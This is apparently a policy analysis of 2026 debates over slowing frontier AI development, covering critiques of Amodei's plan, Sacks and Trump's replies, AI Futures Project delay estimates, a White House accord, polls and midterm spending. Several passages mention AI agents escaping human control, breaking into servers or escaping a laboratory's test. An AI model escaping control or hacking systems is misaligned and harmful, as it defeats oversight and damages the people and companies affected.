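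Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei never explains what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and engineers to produce drones. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when discussing China, that it will obey whichever government owns it. Amodei could answer that he mentions both dangers, since he expects careless Chinese projects to lose control of their AI or, if they don't, to dominate. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he warns, as Aschenbrenner did, that a growing American lead could tempt China to act early.

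### Replies from Trump, Sacks and Beijing

Trump rejected the slowdown within days. He said "whoever wins AI wins", called the fear of AI a hoax, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took his side. Trump's question is a poor objection to Amodei's plan, because the plan wouldn't bankrupt anyone, and rules that slow every company equally can even help the ones in front.

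In a post of 13 September, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need nobody's permission to do so, because they are the only companies at the frontier and say their lead is growing. If they refuse to slow down until they get the regulation they want, he will see it as another attempt at regulatory capture. He thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

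This is a fair challenge to a company that says its unreleased models are dangerous. If its rivals are far behind, it will lose few customers by testing for an extra month. But Sacks also says that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for the two companies "to agree not to build it", and in the same post he tells them to stop pretending that they need an exemption from antitrust law. Each company may legally slow down by itself, but an agreement between them about how fast to develop their products is the sort of deal between competitors that antitrust law exists to prevent. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

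Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen strict liability, under rules that apply from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Such a system can leave out a lot, as the European rules do. They compensate individuals for injury and for damage to private property and data, so a company couldn't claim under them if an AI agent broke into its servers. It would have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence. An agent that escapes from a laboratory's test may not count as a product under the rules, because nobody has put it on the market yet. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and the combination seems better suited to the incidents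 of 2026 than either alone.

Other critics distrust Amodei but reach the opposite conclusion to Sacks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, is preparing to go public, and talks of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and sees regulation as a way to change what companies find profitable.

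The evaluators' independence is a problem for everyone who favors Amodei's first step. Sacks says that METR, the nonprofit Amodei names as a possible evaluator, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The New Indian Express adds that a bank supervisor employs its own examiners, whereas an AI company would invite its evaluators, contract with them and keep a narrow right to redact parts of their reports. A public agency that chose and paid the evaluators would meet both objections, but it would need enough money to hire people the laboratories also want to hire.

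Beijing dismissed the plan as fear-mongering, and Chinese state media treated it as an attempt to contain China. The third step is therefore the least likely to happen soon, at least in the form Amodei proposed. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Amodei models his speed limit on AI self-improvement on the SALT nuclear arms agreements, but those capped missile launchers, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

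### The AI Futures Project finds the plan too weak

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports Amodei's risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators. He also likes the waiting period but doesn't think it would gain much time. The table gives his group's median estimates of how much each measure would delay two events.

| Measure | Delay to AI that does all AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
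|---|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months |
| A 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

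These figures come from the group's forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The first row also assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is more than Amodei asked for. But if the estimates are roughly right, a 60- to 90-day wait would fit inside a seven-month American lead. It would pass Amodei's test about China but gain far less than the year or two he hopes for.

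Lifland thinks even two years would be too few. He expects that learning how to make superintelligent AI safe, with confidence, will take many years of slower progress. Since no American lead is that long, he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but go as slowly as possible without losing.

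Lifland would also limit the compute that companies may spend on AI research. He prefers this to blocking models that become more capable without becoming safer. He doubts that method because nobody yet knows how to assess the risks well, so officials and companies would argue over every decision. A limit on compute is easier to state and check, but it also restricts harmless research.

Amodei, who runs a laboratory, believes that a year or two for safety work would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland, who forecasts AI for a living, believes the work will take many years. Both views are judgements, as neither man has measured how long the work would take. Both would start with evaluators and a waiting period, so a law could introduce those measures before the two men agree on the timing.

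### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems. It is also to give an internal team the power to check this monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

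The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended without signing. The document leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

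| | White House accord | Amodei's proposed law | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Compulsory tests, and evaluators inside each company | The same as Amodei |
| Power to block a model | None | The government | The government |
| Limit on speed | None | A wait before a new model helps to build the next | A pause in AI research, then a slowdown agreed with China |

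The accord still conceded something to the safety advocates, because the signatories promised the president that their products wouldn't hack anyone. Companies don't usually make that promise about products they describe as ordinary tools. The New Indian Express reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) telephoned Trump to stop a proposed self-regulating body, because they thought it would entrench the three leading laboratories. All three signed the accord the following month. They may have found it acceptable because it gives no outside body power over anyone.

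On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows it, and to propose a definition within 60 days. Using the term for present-day chatbots makes it harder to write, or even discuss, the ban on superintelligence that some safety advocates want.

Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety. In October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI largely as a matter of national security. That view could lead to stricter security at AI laboratories as easily as to faster AI development.

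He kept to his position abroad, rejecting "globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 19 November. That would include the global standards body that Amodei suggested. His refusal doesn't rule out everything in Amodei's third step, because the United States and China had already agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which involves no regulation.

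### What the polls measure

Most Americans say they want AI safety rules, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, about 80% of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Almost as large a majority in the same survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

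Supporters of pacing can quote the first answer, and supporters of racing the second. Many people evidently gave both, which is consistent because a country can have safety rules and a lead. But their answers don't show which they would choose if a particular rule made the country lose its lead. The first question also combined AI safety with data security, and some people who worry about data security have no opinion on superintelligence.

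Later that year, a Future of Life Institute survey found that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, while 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That doesn't make its figures false, but the wording makes it easy to agree that something dangerous-sounding should be safe first. A useful follow-up would add a sentence about China continuing alone for half the respondents, then compare the two halves to see how much the race argument changes people's minds.

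Both surveys came before the 2026 incidents, so they can't show what effect the incidents had. They also measured views on AI separately from other issues, and a voter may strongly support AI safety rules but still choose a candidate because of prices or health care.

Opinion about AI was changing for other reasons too. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August people were far angrier about data centres than about the July incident. She thinks the two worries then merged, as people who already disliked the companies began to believe the warnings about agents. Senator Bernie Sanders helped bring the warnings to the left, and safety advocates appeared on the shows of Joe Rogan and Tucker Carlson, whose audiences have little in common with Sanders's.

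This alliance makes the safety movement larger but makes it harder to tell what its supporters want. Someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or water wants it built elsewhere or not at all, and may have no view about testing frontier models, while a safety advocate may want strict tests and have no objection to the building.

### Campaign money and the midterms

Two networks of political groups spent heavily in the elections of 3 November to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants one light set of national rules instead of many state laws. Public First, founded by two former congressmen, one Republican and one Democrat, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million. Each network supports candidates from both parties.

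| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending per candidate backed | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

The figures don't show that voters preferred the accelerationist side or that its money worked better, because a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Most House seats are safe for one party. A group that wants allies in Congress has good reason to support safe candidates, who will remember the help, but changing who gets elected requires spending in close contests.

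An example with invented odds shows how much this matters. Suppose a candidate in a safe seat wins 97% of the time, a candidate in a contested seat wins half the time, and campaign money has no effect whatever. If 36 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats and 12 in contested ones, it should expect

36 × 0.97 + 12 × 0.5 = 40.9 winners

If three of Public First's 17 candidates were in safe seats and 14 in contested ones, it should expect

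3 × 0.97 + 14 × 0.5 = 9.9 winners

These are almost exactly the results that the two networks had. The example shows that a difference between 85% and 59% can arise even if no voter cares about AI. It doesn't show that the networks' money was wasted or that their candidates really divided in this way. Only the contested seats can reveal much, and anything from five to nine heads in 14 coin tosses would be unremarkable.

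The national swing also makes each network's influence harder to judge. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election, and in 2026 the Democrats won both houses. A swing of three points turns a Democrat's expected defeat by 49 to 51 into a victory by 52 to 48, whatever the candidate thinks about AI. A network would therefore have looked more persuasive than it was if it backed more Democrats in close races, and less persuasive than it was if it backed more Republicans.

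The advertisements don't always mention AI, either. Earlier in the campaign, Leading the Future's network opposed Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. One of its advertisements attacked him over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities, so any vote it changed was about immigration.

Exit polls such as NBC's can help a little, because they survey people who have just voted. They can show that people who worry about AI voted more for one party, but not that the worry caused the vote. For example, a Democrat who distrusts Trump may distrust AI companies because their leaders appear with him at the White House. Unless the questions separate agents that escape control from data centres, jobs and electricity bills, an answer about "AI" could be about any of them.

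Primaries in safe seats would be better evidence, since the candidates belong to the same party and the national swing doesn't affect them. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could show voters pairs of invented candidates and vary their positions on safety tests, data centres and China at random. With enough voters, they could estimate how much support each position wins or loses when the others stay the same.
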